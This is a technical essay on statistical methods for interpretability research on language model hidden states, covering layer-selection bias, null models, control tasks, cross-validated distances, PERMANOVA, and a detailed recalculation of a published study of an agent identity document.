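The best layer is also a poor estimate of where a model represents something. When Noël resampled the test questions, the peak moved across 26% of the layers in a typical model and 83% in the most extreme case, though its height varied less. The highest scores were almost equal, so small changes in the data could change which layer scored highest.

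Another claim held up better. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reported a correlation of 0.600 between model size and probe score. Choosing the best layer accounted for about 30% of a typical score, but the amount was similar in small and large models, so subtracting it left a correlation of 0.561. Noël lacked the data for a stronger check, which would repeat the test with meaningless directions.

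Fixing one layer in advance avoids the search. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) chose the layer 75% of the way through each model, tested it with 5,000 permutations, and used four other depths only as checks. The Qwen model's largest departure from the control was −0.286, at the chosen layer. The Phi model had only a small departure of −0.057, at the halfway point. The paper concluded that the separation was unstable, whereas one that reported the best layer for each model might have presented these results as two instances of one effect.

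A search is still reasonable as a first step. *StateSwap* (2026) calculates a paired d for blocks of adjacent coordinates at each layer and uses the scores to find layers worth examining. With 4,096 coordinates and blocks of 64, each layer would have 4,033 overlapping blocks. The top scores can guide the next experiment, but measuring the size of the effect requires new prompts.

### How much the score depends on the chosen prompts

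A d computed on held-out data at a layer fixed in advance still depends on the wording used to build the direction. Noël wrote six texts announcing an evaluation and six describing ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs. Each pair introduced the same tasks, so only the framing varied. Noël built a direction from each pair for four sizes of Qwen2.5 and measured how the score changed with model size.

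The correlation between score and model size depended on which texts were paired. For one evaluation text, about a monitored trial, the correlation was +0.94 when it was paired with a text about an agent partway through a job, −0.02 with one about a commercial service, and −0.82 with one about a private chat. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

A correlation across only four models can easily be extreme, so the range alone proves little. Noël found stronger evidence by recalculating each pair's trend on separate halves of the test questions. The two halves gave similar trends, with an estimated reliability of 0.874 for the full set, so the trends reflect the framings more than the choice of test questions. Two directions built from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different framings averaged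 0.37.

Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. More test questions would barely improve the comparison, because different framings rank the models differently. Noël estimates that a reliable ranking needs about nine framings if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. These figures come from one family of four models. Repeating the design on two other families gave the same pattern but different magnitudes.

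### "Think" and "don't think"

Two replications from 2026 show how a small standardised difference can be real. Both repeat an experiment that Lindsey published at Anthropic in 2025. The researcher tells the model to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated concept such as aquariums, and measures the cosine similarity between a vector for that concept and the hidden states of the sentence's tokens. The sentence is the same in both conditions, so its length and wording cannot explain the result.

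One replication tested Gemma 3 27B with 50 concepts and 50 sentences. It added prompts that never mentioned the concept, because even "don't think about aquariums" contains the word. The researcher excluded 716 responses that departed from the required text. Of these, 712 were in the "think" condition, where the model often worked the concept into its sentence. The researcher expects that the exclusions weakened the effect, if they changed it at all, because the model may have represented the concept most strongly in the excluded responses.

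As a baseline, the researcher measured similarity to 99 unrelated concepts. The spread of those similarities was much larger than the difference between "think" and "don't think". But when the researcher subtracted the "no mention" value for the same concept and sentence, "think" was clearly higher in the second half of the network, while "don't think" was barely above zero.

Both results can be true because the cosine varies far more across concepts and sentences than between instructions. Suppose the instruction raises the cosine by 0.01, the standard deviation across concept–sentence pairs is 0.05, and the correlation between conditions is 0.98. The ordinary d is then 0.2 and the paired d is 1. The paired d is large because the instruction has a consistent effect, but the small ordinary d means that a single cosine would reveal little about which instruction the model had received.

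The other replication tested 14 models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. Its baseline was the range containing 95% of the similarities to unrelated concepts, whereas Lindsey's was zero. Every model exceeded the 95% range in the "think" condition. To compare models, the researchers divided each concept's largest gap by its standard deviation across 50 sentences, and found no clear trend with model size. They searched the same 19 relative depths in every model, so deeper models did not get more chances at a high value, but each model's maximum is still somewhat inflated.

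An unrelated-concept baseline would be more informative if it were also paired. Any instruction to think about a concept might raise activation along many concept vectors at once. Subtracting the average change for unrelated concepts on the same sentences would isolate the change specific to the named concept.

The researcher who tested Gemma found a much weaker effect than the original, but noted that Lindsey's paper does not specify whether its shaded bands show standard deviations or standard errors. With 50 concepts, a standard error is about a seventh of a standard deviation, so the two graphs would roughly agree if the bands showed standard errors.

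The size of the effect also depended on how it was measured. The same researcher used a tool that translates hidden states into written descriptions, then had a language model rate from 0 to 100 how clearly each description referred to the concept. The average rating was 54.4 for "think", 1.2 for "don't think" and 0.04 for no mention. This test covered only eight concepts and 16 sentences, but it suggests that a small difference in cosine can accompany a very clear difference on another measure.

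### What to report

Westfall argues that standardised effect sizes are generally a poor way to summarise data and that differences in meaningful units are better. This advice is hard to follow for activations, because a difference of 0.2 along a direction has no everyday meaning and the scale varies between layers and models. *Effect Sizes* notes that researchers often standardise because a scale is unfamiliar. A paper can report both the raw difference and d, along with the typical difference between unrelated prompts at the same layer.

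A study should fully describe the denominator of d, including what varies, how many tokens each average covers, and whether the comparison is paired. A paired study should also give the correlation between conditions or the ordinary within-condition d, so that readers can convert between the paired and ordinary values. A d calculated from pairwise distances uses the spread of those distances as its denominator, so it is not comparable to any value in the first table. A later section recalculates a published d of this kind.

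The interval around the effect should reflect variation between prompts, not just between repeated runs of the same prompts. In *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, Korun (2026) used 15 prompts for each of three kinds of hallucination in GPT-2 and generated text from them 20 times with different random seeds. Prompts that combined obscure technical terms led to hidden states about 3% shorter than the others in 19 of the 20 runs, but the difference from each of the other two groups was significant in at most four runs. Because all the runs used the same prompts, their agreement is weak evidence that the effect would hold for new ones.

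These intervals matter most in small studies. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, points out that a paired comparison with 20 participants is significant only if the observed d exceeds 0.47, whatever the true effect is. The same threshold applies to a comparison of 20 matched prompts.

For the example at the start of this section, with 50 unpaired prompts per condition, an adequate report might read: "On prompts not used to choose the direction or layer, persona prompts scored 0.20 higher than plain prompts (95% interval over prompts, 0.16 to 0.24). This is 1.79 standard deviations of the 400-token prompt averages and 0.20 standard deviations of individual tokens." The report should also give the number of layers, pooling rules and measures tried, and the score that the same search produces with shuffled labels.

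## Could the same clusters appear if there were no effect?

A null model generates data that lack the claimed effect but are otherwise as similar as possible to the real data. A researcher runs the whole analysis on these data and compares the outcome with the real result. The most familiar null model shuffles the condition labels, but this breaks every link between condition and activations, including links due to prompt length or layout. The real result can therefore differ from the shuffled results because of these confounds alone. Other null models leave more of the confounds in place.

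| Null model | What a result well above it rules out | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Condition labels shuffled between prompts | Chance | Any systematic difference between the prompts |
| Words scrambled within each prompt | Vocabulary and length alone | Layout, phrasing or sentence content |
| Untrained network | The text and the network's design alone | A confound that the trained network represents well |
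| Random directions | Separation that almost any direction would show | A direction that tracks a confound |
| Unrelated prompts of the same form | The template, length and construction of the prompt sets | Confounds found only in the real prompts |

Scrambling the words doesn't change the average of a prompt's token embeddings, provided the tokens stay the same, so the null separation starts out as large as the real one. A drop in separation in later layers is harder to interpret, because scrambled text is unlike what the network usually processes.

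Unrelated prompts require more writing but test the design more directly. Suppose the persona prompts use one template and the plain prompts use another. The researcher can fill both templates with the same cooking instructions and measure the distance between the two sets of activations. Any separation then comes from the templates.

Random directions provide a chance level for measures of overlap. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the variation between words lies along the direction that separates nouns from verbs. At the deepest layer of six models, the share was between 0.35% and 0.67%. These shares are small, but a random direction in a space of 2,048 dimensions captures only about 0.05%. Across the two grammatical distinctions in the study, the overlap was 3.9 to 13 times the chance level.

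A random rotation can serve as a null model for claims about individual coordinates, but not for claims about clusters. Applying the same random rotation to all the hidden states at a layer preserves every distance and angle between them, so the clusters don't change.

### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain locations that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of locations tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, since many methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

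The paper's first demonstration used 300 sentences from film reviews and a randomly initialised BERT. Some principal components of the averaged hidden states correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple probe did better than guessing. Correcting for multiple comparisons would make the correlations non-significant. A more serious problem, according to the paper, is results that are far above chance but no better than those from a random network.

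To look for such results, it compared trained networks with 100 randomised copies on three tasks:

| Task | Network | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer did better | No layer did significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers did significantly better |
| Location of named places | Pythia 160M | Large effects, even from token embeddings | The final layers did significantly better |

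The p-value for each comparison is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1},$$

where B is the number of randomised copies and k is the number that score at least as high as the trained network. With 100 copies, a p-value above 0.05 means that at least five copies matched or beat the trained network. Twenty copies are enough for a p-value just below 0.05.

A random network can do this well because it still gives each word its own vector. Averaging those vectors produces a compressed word count, like the averaged token embeddings in the earlier section on wording. A probe can then learn that "terrible" goes with negative reviews, so a fully randomised network is close to a text-only baseline. The test on place names kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the later blocks. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and the output of the last random block still explained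 about 38%. Most of the geographic information was therefore available before the network did any processing.

Despite the sentiment result, BERT may have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies grew in later layers, and failing to detect a difference is not evidence that the two are equal. A probe that does better on a trained network than on a random one could also be relying on something other than the intended property. Training probably improves a network's representation of layout too, so Devbunova's standard probe might well pass this test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls the comparison with randomised networks a low bar.

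Its larger proposal is to treat explanations as statistical estimates. The researcher first states which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. For a probe, these might be the labels of new prompts, linear classifiers, and the error rate. If q is a question drawn from the chosen set and D measures the error in an answer, the best explanation e minimises

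$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D(\text{true answer to } q,\ \text{answer from } e)\right].$$

A study has only a sample of questions and data, so it should report an estimate of the best explanation together with its uncertainty.

Sometimes two incompatible explanations fit the data equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. For example, if every persona prompt is longer than every plain one, "this direction tracks persona" and "this direction tracks length" predict every label equally well. To distinguish them, researchers need to add short persona prompts and long plain ones. The formal framework does not determine which prompts to add, so researchers still have to think of the rival explanation themselves. The framework is useful because researchers who apply it must state what they measured, what they compared it with, and which alternatives remain.

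### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict the tags. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

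| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear and neural network probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have got most of its accuracy from memorising words. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

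*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that hidden states contain no information about random tags. Its own probing method scored 74% on a control task, which would make it the least selective method in the study, but other tests suggested the opposite. The objection is reasonable because hidden states encode which word is present, and the random tag depends only on the word. Low selectivity may therefore reflect how easily word identity can be read from the hidden states, as well as the probe's ability to memorise.

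In a study of prompt conditions, the researcher can give all prompts from the same template or source the same random label, then test the probe on new prompts from those sources. High accuracy would show that the probe can distinguish between sources. Shuffling labels between individual prompts would not reveal this, because the shuffled labels follow no pattern that could carry over to new prompts.

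*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls of this type. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning leads to success when inserted into another run. Hidden states from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gives all hidden states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among them. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain their performance.

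### Why distances are positive when nothing differs

Distances cannot be negative, so noise pushes them upward. The previous section showed this for two conditions of equal size with no true difference. In general, if the conditions have m and n prompts, true mean activations μ_x and μ_y, and the same covariance matrix S, the independent errors in the two sample means add to the true squared distance:

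$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar x - \bar y\rVert^2 = \lVert \mu_x - \mu_y\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}(S)\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

With 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1 and ten prompts per condition, sampling noise adds about 819 to the expected squared distance between the two sample means. The sample means are therefore about 28.6 apart even if the true means are identical. A true difference of length 5 would raise this distance only to about 29.1.

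The bias can also create a false pattern among several conditions. Suppose conditions A and B have 50 prompts each, condition C has 10, and all three have the same true mean. The expected squared distance is 164 between A and B but 492 between C and either of the others, so C looks like an outlier only because it has fewer prompts.

Neuroscientists have studied this problem closely because brain recordings are noisy. In *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) simulated four conditions with identical true activity and a noise correlation of 0.15 between neighbouring conditions, then compared two models of how the conditions might be grouped. Ordinary distances favoured the model that paired condition 1 with 2 and condition 3 with 4 in 76.8% of simulations. With unbiased distances, each model was favoured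 half the time. The same false grouping can appear in a prompt study if two conditions share a set of questions and a third uses different ones.

### Cross-validated distances

Splitting the data removes this bias. The researcher divides the prompts in each condition into independent halves, 1 and 2, computes the difference between conditions in each half, and takes the dot product of the two differences:

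$$\tilde d^{\,2} = (\bar x_1 - \bar y_1)\cdot(\bar x_2 - \bar y_2).$$

A real difference points the same way in both halves of the data, so it contributes its squared length to the dot product of the two estimates. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it contributes zero on average.

In the simplest case, there is one coordinate and no true difference, and noise makes each half's difference either +1 or −1 with equal probability. The ordinary method averages the two differences and squares the result, which gives 1, 0, 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.5. The cross-validated method multiplies them, which gives 1, −1, −1 or 1, with a mean of zero. Individual cross-validated estimates can be negative, and setting those to zero would bring the bias back.

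*Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) helped establish this method in brain imaging. Using simulations and four sets of brain scans, it found that continuous distances were much more reliable than classification accuracy, partly because a classifier reduces each case to right or wrong. It recommends the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, which is unbiased and has a meaningful zero.

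Splitting the data this way adds variance. Diedrichsen and colleagues show that with M independent parts, the component of the variance that comes from noise alone grows by a factor of M/(M − 1), so it doubles with two parts but rises by only 11% with ten. The parts must be independent, so all the prompts from one source document belong in the same part.

A study can also get an unbiased result from the distances between individual prompts. For squared Euclidean distance, the estimate is

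$$\text{mean between-condition distance} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{mean distance within } X + \text{mean distance within } Y\right).$$

Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, show that this correction and cross-validation are closely related, and equivalent in a version with two observations per condition. The correction needs the distances within both conditions. If the researcher subtracts only the distances within X, the expected result is

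$$\lVert \mu_x - \mu_y\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}(S_y) - \mathrm{tr}(S_x),$$

which is positive whenever Y is more spread out than X, even if the means are the same.

The correction works less well for angles. Caplette and Lippé note that it cannot completely remove the bias from correlation distance, and cosine distance has the same problem because noise also changes the vector lengths in the denominator. In the earlier example with 100-token persona prompts, 30-token plain prompts and no difference in content, the corrected cosine distance is about 0.02 instead of zero. This error is still much smaller than the 0.16 gap between the uncorrected between-condition distance and the distance within the persona condition.

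In a split-half study of language models, Houghton and colleagues divided each word's occurrences into two sets, estimated its noun and verb representations separately in each, and kept only what the two sets agreed on. This guards against noise from the particular sentences sampled, but not against confounds, because a difference caused by length or layout appears in both halves.

### Calibrating similarity scores

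Scores that compare two models or layers also have a baseline above zero. This matters for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that neural networks' representations converge as the networks grow, even between image models and text models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested how much of the evidence depends on model size.

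Model size can raise scores in two ways. Wider models have more coordinates, which raises the chance level of scores such as linear CKA. By the approximation given earlier, two unrelated random tables with 1,024 rows would score about 0.43 with 768 coordinates each and 0.80 with 4,096. Deeper models have more layers to compare, which makes a high score more likely when the best match between layers is reported.

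Gröger and colleagues used 1,024 pairs of images and captions and 204 pairs of vision and language models. To estimate the chance level, they shuffled the items in one model so that the captions no longer matched the images. They applied the same shuffle to every layer and kept the best score, as in the maximum-statistic test described earlier. If τ is the threshold that only about 5% of shuffled results exceed, the calibrated score is

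$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, and any score below the threshold becomes zero.

The next table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language models' ability.

| Score | What it compares | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Overall arrangement | 0.86 | 0.45 |
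| Procrustes distance | Overall arrangement | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are closest | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Mutual nearest neighbours takes each item's ten closest neighbours in one model and measures what share are also among its ten closest in the other, averaged over items. Its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, regardless of model width. More capable models agreed more on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. A version of CKA that counted only nearby pairs showed no agreement after calibration.

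The result weakens the case for convergence in overall arrangement but does not disprove it. Correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are not zero, and setting low scores to zero discards information. Gröger and colleagues say they report the presence or absence of calibrated evidence, not proof. Their null model also assumes no relationship between the two sets of items, so anything images and captions share, including broad topic, counts as agreement. For prompts, the shuffle should keep paraphrases of one document together, because grouped items are not interchangeable.

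### PERMANOVA and unequal spread

PERMANOVA, short for permutational multivariate analysis of variance, tests whether groups differ using only the distances between observations. Anderson (2001) developed it for ecology. For N prompts in G conditions, with n_g prompts in condition g, it calculates total variation and variation within conditions from the squared distances:

$$SS_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2, \qquad SS_W = \sum_{g}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i<j \text{ in } g} d_{ij}^2.$$

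The test statistic compares variation between conditions with variation within them:

$$\text{pseudo-}F = \frac{(SS_T - SS_W)/(G-1)}{SS_W/(N-G)}.$$

Shuffling the labels shows how large pseudo-F gets by chance. In the six-prompt example from the first section, the total variation based on Euclidean distances is 90.7, of which 25.3 is within conditions. Pseudo-F is 10.3 and R², the share of variation that condition accounts for, is 72%, but the p-value is still 0.1.

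Shuffling assumes that, when there is no effect, the conditions have the same distribution, including the same spread. Unequal spread can therefore produce a significant result even if the conditions have the same mean. In the simple model of averaging, a 30-token prompt has 3.3 times as much noise variance as a 100-token prompt. The table gives the ratio of pseudo-F's expected numerator to its expected denominator when the conditions differ only in prompt length. Under shuffling, the ratio is about 1.

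| 30-token prompts | 100-token prompts | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 25 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.5 |

When the smaller condition is more spread out, its mean is imprecise and tends to land far from the other mean, while the larger, tighter condition keeps the denominator of pseudo-F small. With many effective dimensions, pseudo-F varies little between shuffles, so a value of 2 would be highly significant. When the larger condition is more spread out, the test can miss a real difference. In simulations, Anderson and Walsh (2013, *PERMANOVA, ANOSIM, and the Mantel test in the face of heterogeneous dispersions*) found that PERMANOVA tolerates unequal spread when the groups are the same size, but not when they differ in size.

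Researchers often add a second test, PERMDISP, which compares how far observations lie from their group's centre. PRIMER-e's *Concluding remarks*, from the guide to a statistics package for ecologists, explains how to read the two tests together. If only PERMANOVA is significant, the centres differ. If both are significant, the spreads differ, and the centres may differ too.

In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) used PERMDISP to rule out layers before choosing one. They ran 51 excerpts from six clinical instruments through Gemma 3 27B. Of these, 19 describe mood, 24 bodily symptoms and 8 suicidality. They applied PERMANOVA at each of 63 points in the network, using eight distance measures, but considered only layers where PERMDISP gave p > 0.05. The largest remaining pseudo-F was 6.91, at layer 21 with Euclidean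 distance, where PERMDISP gave p = 0.43.

A non-significant PERMDISP result does not prove equal spread. With only eight excerpts in one group, the test could miss a large difference, and with fewer excerpts, even more layers would pass. The cut-off can also accept one layer and reject another on similar evidence. The best layer for plain cosine distance qualified with p = 0.069 but would have been excluded at p = 0.049. PERMDISP measures only overall spread, so it can miss that two groups are stretched in different directions.

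Unequal spread is unlikely to explain the result at layer 21. If the three groups had the same mean, unequal spread would raise the expected ratio most when only the suicidality excerpts varied. For groups of 19, 24 and 8, the expected ratio would be 2.9 in that case, less than half the observed 6.91. However, a single value can stray from its expectation when a few directions account for most of the variation.

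The causes of the separation remain unclear. Excerpts about sleep and appetite use different words from excerpts about suicide, and Zhu and colleagues did not report a text-only baseline. They did correct a layout problem. In a pilot, excerpts from one instrument formed their own cluster because they were bullet-point lists, so they had a language model rewrite all the texts as third-person prose.

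The simplest protection against unequal spread is to use the same number of prompts in each condition. When that is impossible, the researcher can report the ratio of the spreads with a confidence interval, or use a form of the test that allows for unequal spread. PRIMER-e's *Allow heterogeneous dispersions in PERMANOVA* describes such a test.

A PERMANOVA can also be significant when the effect is tiny. In *Two-Faced Social Agents*, Suresh (2025) had models solve mathematics problems as people of low, middle or high socioeconomic status, then compared text embeddings of their reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the p-value was below 0.001, but status accounted for only 0.43% of the variation. For GPT-5, status accounted for 0.04%, with a p-value of 1.000. Suresh interprets the GPT-5 result as a complete collapse of the personas into one identity.

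The GPT-5 figure is suspiciously low, since shuffled labels give an average R² of 2/1,259, or 0.16%, with three groups and 1,260 responses. This is probably because every persona solved the same 28 problems, so the real groups contain the same mix of problems, but shuffling makes the mix uneven. The shuffled groups then look more different from each other than they should, which could hide a real effect of persona. Shuffling status between whole personas, rather than individual responses, would keep the mix of problems the same.

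### What t-SNE, UMAP and PCA plots can show

Suresh also plotted the embeddings with t-SNE. t-SNE converts the distances from each point into probabilities that other points are its neighbours, then arranges the points to match those probabilities as closely as possible. UMAP builds a network of nearest neighbours and draws it so that linked points stay close. Both adjust to the local density of the data, so a tight cluster and a loose one can look the same size. Both can also split continuous data into separate clusters, and the plot can change with the settings and the random starting point.

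Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the points onto a flat plane, so two points can never be farther apart on the plot than they are in the full space. A gap between groups on a PCA plot is therefore a real gap in the data. An overlap is less informative, since the groups may separate along a direction that the plot leaves out. For this reason, a PCA plot should show how much of the variation each axis covers.

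All three methods are useful for finding outliers, duplicated prompts and unexpected groups, such as excerpts formatted as bullet points, but they can't show why a group exists. For example, eight paraphrases of one document will usually form a separate cluster on a t-SNE plot, whatever the document is about, because each is most similar to the others.

A better comparison for these plots than shuffled labels is a plot of unrelated prompts with the same templates, lengths and number of paraphrases. Shuffling the labels is not a useful null model because the methods, in their standard forms, don't use the labels, so shuffling only changes the colours of the points. The researcher can mix the real plot with several plots of unrelated prompts and ask a colleague who has not seen the data to pick out the real one.

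Plots whose axes do depend on the labels need more caution. If one axis is the difference between the condition means, the circularity described in the previous section can make pure noise form two compact, widely separated clusters. Such a plot should show only prompts that were not used to choose the axis.

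## What happens when these checks are applied to a published result?

The first section used Vasilenko's *Identity as Attractor* to illustrate the usual procedure. It is also a good study to check in detail, because Vasilenko committed the plan to a public repository before collecting data, fixed the layers in advance, and published several controls, including some with awkward results. The recalculations below use the published means, standard deviations and counts, not the raw activations.

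The identity document describes YAR, an AI agent meant to keep its character and memory across sessions. It has 609 words, mostly in Russian, with commands in JSON. It sets out the agent's drives, a reasoning loop, a memory system and a profile of its user. Vasilenko wrote the seven paraphrases by hand, because a language model might have given them a common style. The seven control documents describe other agents, including a legal advisor and a language tutor. The experiment used the same documents with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and then Gemma 2 9B Instruct.

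| Model | Layer | Mean distance between YAR documents | Mean distance from YAR to control documents | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8 | 0.0106 | 0.0260 | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Llama | 16 | 0.0121 | 0.0329 | 1.4 × 10⁻³³ |
| Llama | 24 | 0.0070 | 0.0221 | 2.8 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| Gemma | 8 | 0.0035 | 0.0107 | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁷ |
| Gemma | 16 | 0.0032 | 0.0082 | 1.0 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| Gemma | 24 | 0.0027 | 0.0075 | 3.2 × 10⁻²⁹ |

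Cohen's d was above 1.8 in every row. At layers 8 and 24 of Llama, every pair of YAR documents was closer together than any YAR document was to any control. Vasilenko concludes on the project page that the identity document acts as "a set of coordinates" in activation space.

### Fifteen documents and one identity

The p-values come from t-tests that treat 28 distances between YAR documents and 56 distances from YAR documents to controls as independent. This is pseudoreplication, because all 84 come from the same 15 documents. Each YAR document contributes to 14 of the distances and each control to 8.

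Vasilenko also ran a permutation test with 10,000 shuffles, none of which produced a difference larger than the observed one, and reported p < 10⁻⁴. Vasilenko does not state whether the test shuffled the documents' labels or the distances. Shuffling the documents' labels cannot validly give a p-value that low, because there are only 6,435 ways to label eight of 15 documents as YAR. The true labelling is one of them, so the smallest valid p-value is 1/6,435, or about 0.00016.

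The problem is clearer in a later control, which compares the eight YAR documents with only three others. There are 165 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.006, but Vasilenko again reports p < 10⁻⁴. The test either shuffled individual distances, which repeats the error in the t-test, or did not count shuffles that reproduced the true labels.

*Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many software packages return a p-value of exactly zero when no shuffle gives a result as extreme as the real one. The formula from the previous section, which adds one to both counts, gives 1/10,001 here. But *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that this formula is exact only if the shuffles all differ from one another and from the true labelling. Only 6,434 other labellings exist, so 10,000 shuffles must include repeats. Testing every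 labelling would be easier and would give an exact p-value. The true labelling is almost certainly the most extreme, so that p-value would be about 0.00016.

That is still strong evidence against the null hypothesis, but few people would expect this null hypothesis to be true. It assumes that the 15 documents are interchangeable, so that eight versions of one text are no more alike than texts about different agents. A test of whether YAR's identity has an unusual effect would have to use the agent as the unit of analysis. There are only eight agents, including YAR, so the p-value would be 1/8 even if YAR were the most extreme.

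Repeating the experiment in Gemma does not help with this, because the repeat used the same documents. It does show that the clustering occurs in more than one model.

### Two scales for the same effect size

The published d at layer 8 of Llama is 1.912. The two means differ by 0.0154, and the standard deviations are 0.0032 and 0.0036. Dividing the difference by the pooled within-group standard deviation, as is usual, gives 4.4. Dividing it by the standard deviation of all 84 distances together gives 1.9, so Vasilenko evidently used that denominator. The same holds at the other two layers, where the usual formula gives 4.1 and 4.4.

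As an earlier section explained, using a combined standard deviation limits d. With one third of the distances in one group and two thirds in the other, the relation is

$$d_{\text{all}} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{2}{9}d^2}},$$

which can never exceed 2.12. The headline figures of about 1.9 are thus close to the maximum. They understate the separation by the usual convention, though neither version describes how much prompts vary, because both use the spread of distances.

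The choice of scale matters for one of Vasilenko's conclusions. Vasilenko also averaged only the first 512 or 256 tokens of each document and reported d values of 3.09 and 2.37 at layer 8. The 3.09 is above the limit of 2.12, so it must come from a different formula. Vasilenko compared the 3.09 with the 1.9 for full documents and concluded that truncation amplifies the effect. The last two columns below put all three results on the same scales, assuming the truncated values use the usual formula.

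| Tokens averaged (Llama, layer 8) | Distance between YAR documents | Distance to controls | Reported d | d with within-group SD | d with SD of all distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 0.0106 | 0.0260 | 1.91 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| First 512 | 0.0141 | 0.0248 | 3.09 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| First 256 | 0.0106 | 0.0153 | 2.37 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Truncation weakens the effect on either scale, and the same is true at the other layers. With 512 tokens, the highest reported d at any layer is 3.99, below the lowest recalculated value for whole documents, 4.1.

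Vasilenko also inferred that the identity signal is concentrated in the opening sections. The table does not support that, since the gap between the two mean distances falls by 70% when only the first 256 tokens are kept. The gap could shrink because the signal comes later or because shorter averages are noisier. Comparing separate 256-token averages from the beginning, middle and end of each document would distinguish between the two explanations.

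### Do the paraphrases converge?

The term "attractor" comes from *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026), which proposes that a model's layers act together as a contractive mapping, one that brings points closer together each time it is applied. Prompts about the same concept would end up in a small region, whatever their wording. Vasilenko claims to have found geometry consistent with this but does not settle what mechanism produces it.

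Vasilenko notes in support that the distance between YAR documents falls from layer 8 to layer 24 in both models. Their distance to the controls also falls, so a fairer measure is the first distance as a share of the second. In Llama, this share falls from 41% to 37% to 32%, so the YAR documents do move closer together relative to the controls. In Gemma, it goes from 33% to 39% to 36%. The steady decline Vasilenko reports for Gemma is therefore part of a general contraction that also affects unrelated documents.

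For a concept to have an attractor, Chytas and Singh instead require its prompts to be much closer together at some layer than at layer 0, before the first block. Vasilenko's earliest measurement is at layer 8, after a quarter of Llama's layers have processed the text. Without the starting distances, the result cannot show whether the model brought the paraphrases together or whether they were already close because they share so many words.

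The two studies also used different kinds of prompts. Chytas and Singh compared questions about four fictional worlds, and those questions, such as one about Gandalf and one about Mount Doom, have almost no keywords in common. Shared wording is therefore a weaker explanation for their clusters than for the results of the other study, which compared seven complete rewrites of one document.

### Layout, wording and the distances left out

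Vasilenko tested the effect of layout twice. In the first test, replacing the controls' JSON commands with YAR's changed their mean distance from the YAR documents by only 0.0009 in Llama and 0.0004 in Gemma. The second, stricter test used three new documents, for an accountant, a teacher and a fitness coach, with YAR's 11 section headings, its commands and nearly its exact length, so that only the content differed.

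These documents were still much farther from the YAR documents than the YAR documents were from one another. In Llama, though, they were closer than the original controls at all three layers. Vasilenko attributes about 15% of the effect to layout. That figure seems to come from dividing the change, about 0.004, by the whole distance to the controls. The effect is the gap between the two mean distances, and matching the layout reduces that gap by 24% at layer 8, 34% at layer 16 and 26% at layer 24.

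In Gemma, matching the layout closes 26% of the gap at layer 8, 16% at layer 16 and 2% at layer 24. Vasilenko describes Gemma's deeper layers as completely insensitive to layout because the differences there were not significant (p = 0.086 and 0.837). The layer 24 figure fits that description, but the layer 16 figure is too uncertain to rule out an effect.

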